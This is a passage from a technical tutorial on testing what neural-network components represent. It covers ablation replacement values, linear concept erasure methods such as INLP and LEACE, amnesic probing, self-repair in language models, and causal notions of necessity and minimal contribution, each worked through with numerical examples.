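Some variables can't be separated even in principle. For example, a researcher can't erase whether a subject is plural while preserving whether it is a plural noun for people. When every attempt to separate correlated variables fails, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which one the activation represents.

Harding also notes that the ablate and modify conditions are easy to meet, since any movement in the right direction counts, and a small change is less likely to disturb other variables. However, a small change may also affect the output too little to measure. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found a trade-off between changing the target variable fully and leaving others alone in every method it tested. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) scores newer methods on the same two qualities.

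Harding replies more generally that experiments only approximate these conditions, and that better approximations count for more. In the 2023 version of the paper, Harding concludes that whether a component represents a variable is itself a matter of degree. In the revised version, it is the evidence that comes in degrees, and the threshold for calling something a representation depends on what we want to explain. Suppose an intervention with imperfect controls halves the preference for "are". On the earlier view, the carrier might represent number to some degree, while on the later view, the result partly supports the claim that it represents number. The later view seems safer, because a weak result may reflect a poor intervention rather than a weak representation.

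### Representation across tasks

Yetman keeps much of this framework but removes the misrepresentation criterion and the restriction to one task. On this account, an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
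- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman claims that meeting all four conditions is sufficient for representation but takes no position on whether each is necessary, so failing one doesn't rule representation out.

Yetman argues that a representation should explain more than one kind of behaviour, and so drops the task. A map of Toronto, for example, explains how its owner gets between any two points in the city. Suppose a carrier controls the choice between "is" and "are" but doesn't affect whether the model later calls the keys "it" or "they". For Harding, the model uses the carrier's information about number for verb agreement, and pronouns are a separate question. On Yetman's account, the narrow effect weakens the case that the carrier represents number in general, so the researcher should test several tasks that depend on number.

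Yetman accepts that robustness depends on the task and environment, which narrows the difference. In one of Yetman's examples, BERT judged entailment by the rule of thumb that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. The rule works on some common test sets and fails on others. Researchers on either side have to state the range of tasks and inputs, and they disagree mainly about how general a conclusion that range supports.

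Yetman rejects the misrepresentation criterion because accuracy and success don't always go together. A map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else wrongly is mostly inaccurate, but it serves a driver who stays on the highways. Without the criterion, a tester doesn't need to find and correct the network's own errors, which could be rare in a model that is good at agreement. But Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible, so a researcher could also create an error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* does this in a small model that compares faces. When both faces are smiling, setting the variable for "same expression" to "different" makes the output wrong.

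The accounts also differ on the network that consistently chooses the wrong verb. On Yetman's account, that network could still represent number. But it would fail Harding's test for use, because removing number would make it less certain and so *improve* its score.

### Unit tests for concepts

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned the philosopher Jerry Fodor's criteria for concepts into unit tests, the small pass-or-fail checks that programmers run on code. They gave five image-recognition networks synthetic pictures, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two edge types. Each of the 18 combinations was a class with an invented name. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges.

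A linear classifier predicted the class from each network's final activations, and separate linear probes predicted the layout, shape and edge. Lovering and Pavlick removed an attribute with one step of nullspace projection. They counted accuracy above 75% as high. Chance accuracy was 33% for layout and shape and 50% for edges.

| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `is_grounded` | The classifier names pictures correctly, including pairs that differ in one attribute | About 98% correct on the standard pictures |
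| `is_token_of_type` | A probe for an attribute works on classes it has not seen | Passed, with accuracy around 75% in the harder version |
| `is_modular` | Removing one attribute hides it from its probe but leaves the others readable | Largely passed |
| `is_causal` | Removing one attribute reduces the classifier to chance on that attribute only | All five networks failed |

The last two tests correspond closely to Harding's conditions. `is_modular` checks that an intervention has removed its target and spared other variables, and `is_causal` checks whether the network uses the variable. The networks largely passed `is_modular`, yet the classifier could still tell layouts apart after the layout probe no longer could. This clearly shows that a probe can miss information a receiver can still extract, even when both are linear.

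Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the classifier may have relied on a separate encoding of the whole combination, such as "horizontal ovals", instead of its parts. They also say that the removal method may be at fault, since their test results depend on the tools used to examine the network as well as on the network itself. Later evidence makes the second explanation more plausible. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* compared a removal method with a nearly identical one that substitutes a different value, and found removal much less reliable.

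Harding also accepts any increase in uncertainty and treats a larger effect on the output as stronger evidence. A partial drop in accuracy would therefore give some support to a claim of use, whereas it would count as a failure under `is_causal`. Lovering and Pavlick admit that their 75% threshold is arbitrary, but stating a threshold prevents researchers from deciding after the fact that a small effect was large enough. But requiring accuracy to fall to chance encourages heavy interventions. When Lovering and Pavlick repeated the projection more times, accuracy fell for every attribute, including those they meant to preserve.

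### What to write down before testing

The choice of variables can mislead a researcher before any intervention. Pohl and colleagues give the example of looking for brain activity that represents whether an apple is ripe. If every ripe apple in the study is red and every unripe one is green, activity that represents colour will look as though it represents ripeness. Adding apples that stay green when ripe separates colour from ripeness. Prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet" guard against the same mistake because their two nouns differ in number.

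A plan for the running example could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Variable | Number of the subject, singular or plural. Rivals to hold fixed: number of the nearest noun, whether the subject refers to people, preferred tense |
| Carrier | One specified direction in the stream vector above the last token, after a specified layer |
| Task | Choosing between "is" and "are", scored by the logit difference, with the probability of each word also recorded |
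| Input set | "Key" and "keys" combined with "cabinet" and "cabinets", and the same four combinations for many other noun pairs. Correct answers for testing use, errors for testing misrepresentation, and prompts ending in "will" as a check |
| Predicted effect | Removing number moves the logit difference towards zero for singular and plural subjects alike. Setting the carrier to "singular" favours "is". Prompts ending in "will" don't change |
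| Result against the claim | Reserved probes confirm that the intervention worked, but the logit difference moves no more than it does after random changes of the same size, or it follows the nearest noun |

The plan should also state how far the logit difference has to move and how much the probe results for rival variables may change. If the reserved probes can still decode number after the intervention, the intervention didn't reach its target, so a lack of effect isn't evidence about whether the network uses number. If they can't, a lack of effect is evidence against the claim that the output depends on this carrier for these inputs. The network may still use number if another carrier holds the same information, a kind of redundancy Yetman also warns about.

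## Testing necessity by removing the variable

A carrier is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour fails, or gets worse, without it. To test whether a model needs a carrier of grammatical number to choose between "is" and "are", a researcher takes four steps:

1. Choose the carrier, such as one attention head's output or one direction in the stream vector above "cabinet".
2. Choose a value to put in its place, since the later layers can't run with a number missing.
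3. Make the same kind of change to matched controls, which are other components or directions of the same type, number and size.
4. Measure how much worse the model does, and compare this with the loss under the controls.

### What to put in the carrier's place

Replacing the carrier can lower performance in two ways, called deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024). Deletion removes information that the later layers need. Spoofing gives them misleading information, so they respond as if the input were a different one or unlike anything in training. Only the performance drop from deletion shows that the network needed the carrier.

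Suppose a carrier holds 3 for singular subjects and 7 for plural ones, both equally common, and the logit difference is the carrier's value minus 5. The model then gives the right verb a probability of 0.88. If we measure loss as −ln of that probability, the average loss is 0.13. Each replacement below removes all the information about number, but the losses differ:

| Replacement | What it assumes | Average loss |
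|---|---|---|
| Zero | Later layers treat zero as "no information" | 2.51 |
| Mean over all inputs (5) | Later layers treat the average as neutral | 0.69 |
| Value from a random input (3 or 7) | A wrong value does no more harm than a missing one | 1.13 |
| Optimised constant (also 5 here) | The best constant shows how well the network can do without the carrier | 0.69 |

The model gets a loss of 0.69 if it gives each verb a probability of one half. Replacing the activation with zero pushes the loss above 0.69 because the model then strongly favours "is" on every prompt. Using the activation from a random input also does this, because it carries the wrong grammatical number half the time. In both cases the extra loss comes from spoofing, where the replacement gives the model false information about the number.

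The mean works well here because the later computation is simple. In a real network, the mean may be an activation that no ordinary input produces, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably. An activation taken from a random input avoids that problem, but it can contradict what the rest of the network represents about the current input.

Li and Janson propose the optimised constant, a*, which minimises the average loss over the test inputs:

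a* = argmin_a E[L(M(x, a), M(x))].

Here M(x) is the network's normal output, M(x, a) is its output when a replaces the carrier, and L measures the mismatch between them. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. A random replacement's loss is an average over the losses of different constants, so it can't be lower than the best constant's loss. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and search by gradient descent, so they may not find the exact optimum.

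A comparison of the methods used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and prompts in which it has to work out which of two people receives an object. For the median component, the loss from substituting the optimised constant was 11.1% of the loss from substituting zero, 33.0% of that from the mean and 17.7% of that from random values. Most of what the older methods measured was therefore spoofing. However, the optimised constant depends on the test inputs. In a test of subject number, for example, if 90% of the prompts had plural subjects, the constant would favour "are", and the average loss would look small even though the model failed on most singular subjects. The test set should therefore contain singular and plural subjects equally often.

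### Matched controls

Damage to almost any part of a network can lower its score. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare each set of components with a random set of the same size and the same mix of types:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the chosen set) / normal accuracy.

If a model normally scores 90%, and scores 80% without the random set and 35% without the chosen one, the necessity is 0.5.

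Li and Subramani studied five language models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they selected the attention heads and MLP blocks with the largest estimated effect on the answers and set their outputs to zero. On five of the six tasks, this clearly hurt performance more than removing random components. But removing the components selected for a different task hurt almost as much, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points under one selection method and 5.4 under another. When they selected individual neurons inside the MLP blocks instead, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. The conclusions held when they replaced activations with their means rather than with zero.

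A random control can therefore show that components matter, but not that they matter specifically for one task. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP blocks, which probably do general work. Testing whether components carry grammatical number requires a second kind of control, using either components chosen for an unrelated task or prompts where number is irrelevant.

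Random sets are still useful for rejecting weak candidates. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tested sets of 100 attention heads that supposedly connect text to images and compared each with 20 random sets from the same layers. The sets selected by attention from the query words beat every random set, but the sets selected by attention from the last token did not, although they attended to the image just as heavily.

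### Removing a variable from an activation

Replacing a whole attention head's output removes everything the head contributes. To remove only grammatical number, a researcher has to find the part of the activation that holds it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) for this purpose. It trains a linear probe for the variable and then removes the direction that the probe reads. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

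h′ = h − (w·h)w.

The probe's output, w·h′, is now 0 for every input. The vectors that give an output of zero make up the probe's *nullspace*, which gives the method its name. A new probe may still predict number from another direction, so INLP trains one on the changed activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Each round removes one direction if the variable has two values, and up to one per value if it has more.

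Even a single projection can change how strongly the activation represents another property. Suppose an activation h = (2, 1), with number read along (1, 0) and a second property, such as whether the subject refers to people, read along (0.6, 0.8). Both readings start at 2.0, since 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Projecting out number leaves (0, 1), which cuts the second reading to 0.8. If the model then does worse, the cause may be the change to the second property.

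The projection may also leave some information about number behind. Suppose the network produces four activations equally often: (2, 1) and (2, −4) for plural subjects, and (−2, 4) and (−2, −1) for singular ones. The two properties are independent in this set because their readings take each combination of 2 and −2 equally often. After the first projection, only the second coordinate varies. It is 1 or −4 for plurals and 4 or −1 for singulars, so a probe that labels everything below 2 as plural is right three times out of four. INLP would remove this direction too, which would turn every activation into (0, 0) and erase both number and the second property completely.

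#### Closed-form erasure

*LEACE* (2023) shows that this damage is avoidable. Its central theorem is that linear classifiers can't predict a variable from the activations exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the variable. Here, predicting means achieving a lower average loss than any classifier that ignores the activations, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy. Equal averages prevent prediction because, by Jensen's inequality, a linear classifier's average loss can't be lower than it would be if each activation were replaced by the average for its class. When those averages are equal, the replacements are all identical, so they can't be used to distinguish the classes.

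The method, also called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. Its formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average activation, and W is a matrix that rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated. P projects onto the directions that are correlated with the variable after this rescaling, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a variable with two values, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

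r(h) = h − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d],

where d is the average for one value minus the average for the other.

In the example, the plural average is (2, −1.5) and the singular average is (−2, 1.5), so d = (4, −3) and μ = (0, 0). The covariance matrix has rows (4, −3) and (−3, 8.5), which gives Σ⁻¹d = (1, 0). For h = (2, 1), the numerator is 2 and the denominator is 4, so LEACE subtracts half of d, leaving (0, 2.5). The number reading is 0 and the second reading is still 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0.

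Mean projection is a simpler alternative that removes the direction d itself with a single ordinary projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that mean projection hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while disturbing the vectors' other information less.

| Method | (2, 1) becomes | Number reading | Second reading |
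|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| INLP, first round | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| INLP, second round | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Mean projection | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| LEACE | (0, 2.5) | 0 | 2.0 |

The 1.2 that remains after mean projection no longer carries information about number, because the singular activation (−2, 4) also becomes (1.2, 1.6). But later layers that still read along (1, 0) would respond to it as a weak plural signal, which is a form of spoofing.

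LEACE preserves the second property here only because the two properties are independent. If the data contained only (2, 1) and (−2, −1), plural subjects would always have the higher second reading, and LEACE would turn both activations into (0, 0). The sentences used to fit the method should therefore vary number independently of the properties it could be confused with. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant called SPLINCE that also preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label.

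Linear erasure has other limits. When Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. They also warn that a variable may be hidden across a dataset but readable within one group, such as biographies of nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that equal averages don't remove everything a linear score can detect. If three plurals score 0, 0 and 0, and three singulars score −1, −1 and 2, both averages are 0, yet a randomly chosen plural outscores a randomly chosen singular two times out of three.

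### Amnesic probing and its corrections

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed one property at a time from the activations that feed BERT's word-prediction layer, and measured how often its top prediction was still correct. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was high, at 94%.

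As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All the accuracies below are percentages:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
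| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy doesn't predict how much the model depends on a property. A probe could detect the start of a phrase more accurately than a word's grammatical relation, but removing the information about phrase starts didn't harm the model's word predictions. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word-prediction accuracy after removal was −0.09, with a p-value of 0.87.

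Six properties are too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation, and the raw accuracies aren't comparable because always guessing the most common label is right 86% of the time for named entities but only 11% for grammatical relations. Subtracting these baselines from the probe accuracies raises the rank correlation to 0.77, but that figure is no more trustworthy, since INLP also removed far more directions for the properties with many labels. The phrase boundaries are better evidence. Probes beat the baseline by about 25 points on both phrase starts and phrase ends, and BERT did just as well with this information removed at that layer, though it may have used it in earlier layers.

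A second control added the correct labels back to the damaged activations and retrained the prediction layer. If the missing property caused the drop in accuracy, accuracy should recover. It did for the two part-of-speech properties, but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP had removed other useful information as well. It had taken away 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, leaving only 30.

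Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. Their results are word accuracies in per cent, again from a normal level of 94%:

| Property | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
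| Part of speech, fine-grained | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal now did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the INLP results give no evidence that BERT used those two. LEACE, which removed at most 45 directions, and mean projection both did more harm than their random controls in every case. The corrected results support the original claim that BERT uses these properties, but the effect is much smaller. For grammatical relations, the loss fell from 87 points in the original study to 7.

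The removal method can also change where a variable appears to be located. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time, removing 17 dimensions compared with INLP's 360. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

Because LEACE does less damage, it can also remove a variable from every layer of a model in turn. On LLaMA 7B (2023), removing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. A less precise erasure method raised it to 3.24. On Pythia 12B, the loss after LEACE was 3.20, worse than the 2.66 achieved by predicting tokens from their overall frequency. A model that lacked only part-of-speech information should do at least as well as that baseline, so even LEACE must have disrupted something else in Pythia.

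Random directions are a fairly weak control because most of them carry little of the variation in the activations. A stricter control would also match the size of the change in the activations, or remove a different property that the model is known to use.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) identified the attention heads in GPT-2 that mattered most for detecting each of five linguistic properties, then removed those heads entirely. As in the phrase-boundary result, probe accuracy did not reflect how much the model's predictions worsened.

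### How completely and selectively removal works

These studies judge removal partly by its effect on the model, but a researcher also needs to check the removal itself. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* scores it on two scales from 0 to 1, using probes that played no part in the intervention. *Completeness* measures how close the probe for the target variable comes to complete uncertainty. For a variable with k values, it is

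completeness = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] × TV(p, uniform).

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after removal, the distance from an even split is 0.4 and the completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. At a probability of 0.6, the completeness would be 0.8.

*Selectivity* here measures how little the probes for other variables change, and is unrelated to the control-task score of the same name:

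selectivity = 1 − TV(p_after, p_before) / m,

where m is the largest change possible from the starting probabilities. If the probability that the nearest noun is singular goes from 0.9 to 0.8, then m is 0.9 and the selectivity is 0.89. The harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity gives an overall score, *reliability*, which is low whenever either of them is low.

The paper tested BERT on subject-verb agreement, with the number of the subject as the target and the number of the nearest noun as the variable to protect. These are the results for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

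| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, another linear removal method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep, which sets the opposite number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, so poor classifiers can't explain the gap. The paper suggests that removal itself causes it. AlterRep turns the activation for "boy" into something like the activation for "boys", but no English sentence corresponds to a subject with its number removed. The probes used for checking had therefore never been trained on such activations.

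A low completeness score may therefore mean either that the activations still distinguish singular from plural or that the probe assigns unjustifiably high probabilities when given unfamiliar activations. A probe that gave "plural" a probability of 0.95 on every input would score only 0.1, even if no information about grammatical number remained. Training a new probe on the changed activations would show whether the information is gone. The original probe's response still matters, though, because the network's later layers haven't been retrained either and may make the same error.

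The comparison did not include LEACE or mean projection. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* measured completeness and selectivity on two other language models, but it did not test INLP or LEACE. LEACE's theoretical guarantee is for freshly trained linear classifiers, so its score with fixed probes is still unknown.

### Average loss and necessity on a single input

Ablation studies usually report an average effect, but very different patterns can produce the same average. Suppose the logit difference favours the right verb by 2 on every prompt. Removing grammatical number might lower it to 1 on every prompt, which changes no answers. Or it might lower it to −2 on a quarter of the prompts and leave the rest unchanged, which makes a quarter of the answers wrong. The average loss is 1 in both cases. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed coarse part of speech with LEACE, BERT's accuracy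 on determiners such as "the" fell by 68 points, while its accuracy on verbs didn't change.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, separate these claims using Pearl's three levels of causal question. The first two levels are observation and intervention, and the third concerns what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Ablation normally belongs to the second level, because it measures the effect of a given change over a set of prompts. In their example, an intervention may make a model refuse harmful requests more often over the tested prompts, but that doesn't identify the change that would have made the model refuse one specific request it had complied with.

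For a single prompt, a researcher can run the network again with one vector changed and check whether it still answers correctly. The second run can't show that the new vector is the one the network would have had if it didn't represent grammatical number. A researcher making a claim about a single input should therefore specify the replacement, as in "the model no longer answers 'are' when the mean replaces this direction".

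Some recent studies count how many answers change after the removal. In one test, *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) removed 256 internal features at a time from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Removing the features with the largest estimated influence changed 38.3% of the answers, while removing those with the largest activations changed 8.3%.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, define necessity separately for each example. They showed vision-language models a national flag and asked for the country's capital. They kept only examples that a model answered correctly with the flag and incorrectly with a plain grey image. In the run with the flag, they then replaced the part of the activations associated with the country with its value from the grey-image run. If the answer became wrong, they counted the country as necessary for that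 answer. They also put the country's values from the flag run into the grey-image run to test whether this was sufficient to recover the right answer.

With up to 35 directions for each country, Qwen3-VL-8B recovered the capital in about 85% of examples, but the country's directions were both necessary and sufficient in only 15%. The necessity rate was therefore between about 15% and 30%, so removing the directions left at least about 70% of the original answers unchanged. In every comparison, directions associated with the capital were necessary more often than the country's directions. Across nine models from three families, the necessity rate for the country fell as the models got larger.

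Huang and Wang suggest that other components may also support the answers that persist after the removal. Incomplete removal could produce the same result, because the chosen directions may not contain all of the activation's information about the country. Probes can check for remaining information, but finding backup components requires changing several parts of the network together.

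## Testing contribution when several components carry the variable

A network can use a component that carries the variable and still answer correctly without it. Suppose three components each hold +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and the network answers "are" when their sum is positive and "is" when it is negative. On "The keys near the cabinet", the sum is 3. Setting one component to 0 lowers the sum to 2, and switching it to −1 lowers it to 1, so the answer stays "are". Testing the components one at a time would therefore find none of them necessary, even though the network has no other information about grammatical number.

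The result changes if the experimenter first switches the second carrier to −1, which leaves a sum of 1. Switching the first carrier as well brings the sum to −1, and the answer becomes "is". A fourth carrier could also hold +1 for plural subjects but enter the sum with a weight of zero. Switching it would never change the answer, whatever the other three hold. A one-at-a-time test would give the first and fourth carriers the same score, although the network uses only the first of the two. This kind of redundancy also left each of Calcott and colleagues' two channels with only 0.5 bits of control.

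In this example, the remaining carriers keep their values during the test. In a trained network, later components may change their output when an earlier one is removed. This change, called *self-repair*, also hides the effect of the removal.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the first known case in GPT-2 small. They studied prompts that name two people, one of whom then gives something to the other. After "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by an average of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. They traced this behaviour to a *circuit* of 26 attention heads, a subset of the model's components that produces most of the behaviour. Three of these heads, the name movers, attend to "Mary" from the last token and copy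 the name to the output.

To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once by replacing each head's output with its average over prompts that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search in the damaged model, they found other heads pushing the output towards "Mary". They called eight of these heads "backup name movers", choosing those that had an effect above 2% and didn't belong to another group. A head that had pushed against the right name before the knockout now pushed slightly towards it.

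Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured the *direct effect* of every later layer, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer.

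"The Hydra Effect" describes examples in which ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLPs normally lower the top answer's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer adds 2 to the logit and later layers restore 70% of that, ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6.

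### What happens during self-repair

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. To avoid measuring noise, they averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Self-repair was common in the later layers but incomplete, so ablating a repaired head still caused a small but noticeable change in the logits. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

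One mechanism of self-repair, separate from the backup heads, involves heads that lower the score of a word the model already expects. When the name movers stop promoting "Mary", these heads suppress it less. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), two such heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is a fixed response that was there all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons responsible for just over half the preference for the right verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons on a scale λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal value, at λ = −1 they have their value from the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 they are halfway between. Within that range, the contribution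 of a later component followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5. The component then contributes 0 in the normal model, 0.5 when the signal is neutral, and 1 when the signal is reversed. In an ordinary ablation study, this component would look like a dormant backup that had switched on, although the same rule determines its contribution in all three cases.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and other directions. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at intermediate values fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This evidence favours a gradual response over a switch, but it doesn't rule out other smooth curves. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions that the weights tie to words for truth or falsity,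 so the proportion of negative slopes may differ among other directions.

### Minimal contribution

Redundancy and self-repair both mean that a test should vary the other carriers too. A carrier makes a *minimal contribution* if there is at least one setting of the other carriers under which changing this one changes the output. In symbols, there must be a setting s of the others and two values a and a′ of the carrier such that

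Y(a, s) ≠ Y(a′, s).

In the example, the second and third carriers can take four combinations of +1 and −1. The first carrier determines the answer in the two combinations where those two carriers differ. The first three carriers can take eight combinations, and the fourth carrier determines the answer in none of them.

Wang and colleagues applied this idea to circuits. For each component v of a circuit C, they looked for a set K of other components whose removal makes v matter. The *minimality score* is

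|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|,

where F is the average logit difference when only the listed part of the network works normally. (The formula in the paper's main text omits K from the first term, but its results use the version above.) Suppose two identical circuits run in parallel and either is enough for the right answer. Removing a component of the first does nothing while the second is intact. If K is the whole second circuit, removing that component destroys the behaviour.

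These are some of the scores for the 26 heads, where "10.10" means head 10 in layer 10:

| Head | Removed first (K) | Logit difference before removing the head | After | Score as % of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9, steers attention away from "John" | The three other heads that do this | 0.92 | 0.24 | 19 |
| 11.2, backup | The name movers and four other backups | 1.37 | 0.95 | 12 |
| 10.10, backup | The three name movers | 2.11 | 1.88 | 6 |
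| 9.6, name mover | The two other name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6 |
| 11.9, backup | The other name movers and the negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1 |

Every head in the circuit scored at least 1%, but that is a low threshold, and Wang and colleagues did not report what irrelevant heads would score after a similar search. Taking the absolute value also hides the direction of the effect. Removing head 9.6 raised the logit difference, although that head is supposed to supply the right name. A tester should therefore also report the sign.

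#### Causes as parts of sufficient sets

Philosophers and legal theorists met the same problem in cases such as two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have been enough. The house would have burned without the first fire, yet that fire still seems to be a cause. J. L. Mackie and, later, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that a cause need only be a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Wright's version is known as the NESS test.

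On "The keys near the cabinet", the first two carriers form a sufficient set, because when both hold +1 the answer is "are" whatever the third holds. The first carrier is a necessary element of that set because the second isn't sufficient alone. If the first and third both held −1, the answer would no longer be "are". The fourth carrier isn't a necessary element of any sufficient set.

The NESS test uses only conditions that actually held on a given prompt, whereas a test of minimal contribution can change them. Suppose another carrier affects the verb only when a gate elsewhere in the network is open, and the gate is closed on this prompt. The carrier makes a minimal contribution, because it would affect the verb if the gate were opened, but it did not help cause this answer. The claim that the network *can* use a carrier is therefore weaker than the claim that it did so on a particular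 prompt.

McGrath and colleagues suggest using the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality to divide responsibility between a component and its backup. Halpern's later definition holds other variables fixed only at their actual values. Under this definition, any two of the three carriers together are a cause of "are", since switching both changes the answer, so each carrier is part of a cause.

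#### A statistical version

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, judge whether a component's effect is small enough to call it unnecessary by measuring the effect of connections that should be irrelevant. They work with edges, the connections between components. They first "inflate" a circuit by adding a random path from input to output. Then they remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes on each prompt, on average. Repeating this thousands of times gives a reference distribution.

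The null hypothesis for each edge of the original circuit is that, in over 90% of comparisons, removing the edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does. If the data reject this at the 5% level, after correcting for the number of edges tested, the edge is unnecessary. Two hand-built circuits and two circuits from very small transformers passed this test. The circuit from Wang and colleagues failed, as did another GPT-2 small circuit, which completes a span of years with a later year. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from Wang and colleagues' circuit and 50% from the year circuit without making either match the full model less closely.

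The statistical test removes each edge with nothing else removed first, unlike the method of Wang and colleagues. In the three-carrier network, it would classify all three carriers as unnecessary. Removing many edges together partly guards against this error, because if the discarded edges had been backups for each other, removing them all should have reduced performance. But they could still be backups for edges that remained. The test is better for checking whether a smaller circuit could perform the task than for finding every component that contributes.

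### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Researchers often treat ablation and patching (an interchange intervention) as two ways to measure a component's importance. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved that they measure different quantities, even in a network with no self-repair. In the proof, each carrier i adds βᵢαᵢ(x) to a score whose sign decides the answer. Here αᵢ(x) is the carrier's value on prompt x and βᵢ is its weight. Patching a value from a donor prompt into a receiver prompt changes the receiver's score by

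βᵢ[αᵢ(donor) − αᵢ(receiver)],

while deleting the carrier changes it by

−βᵢαᵢ(receiver).

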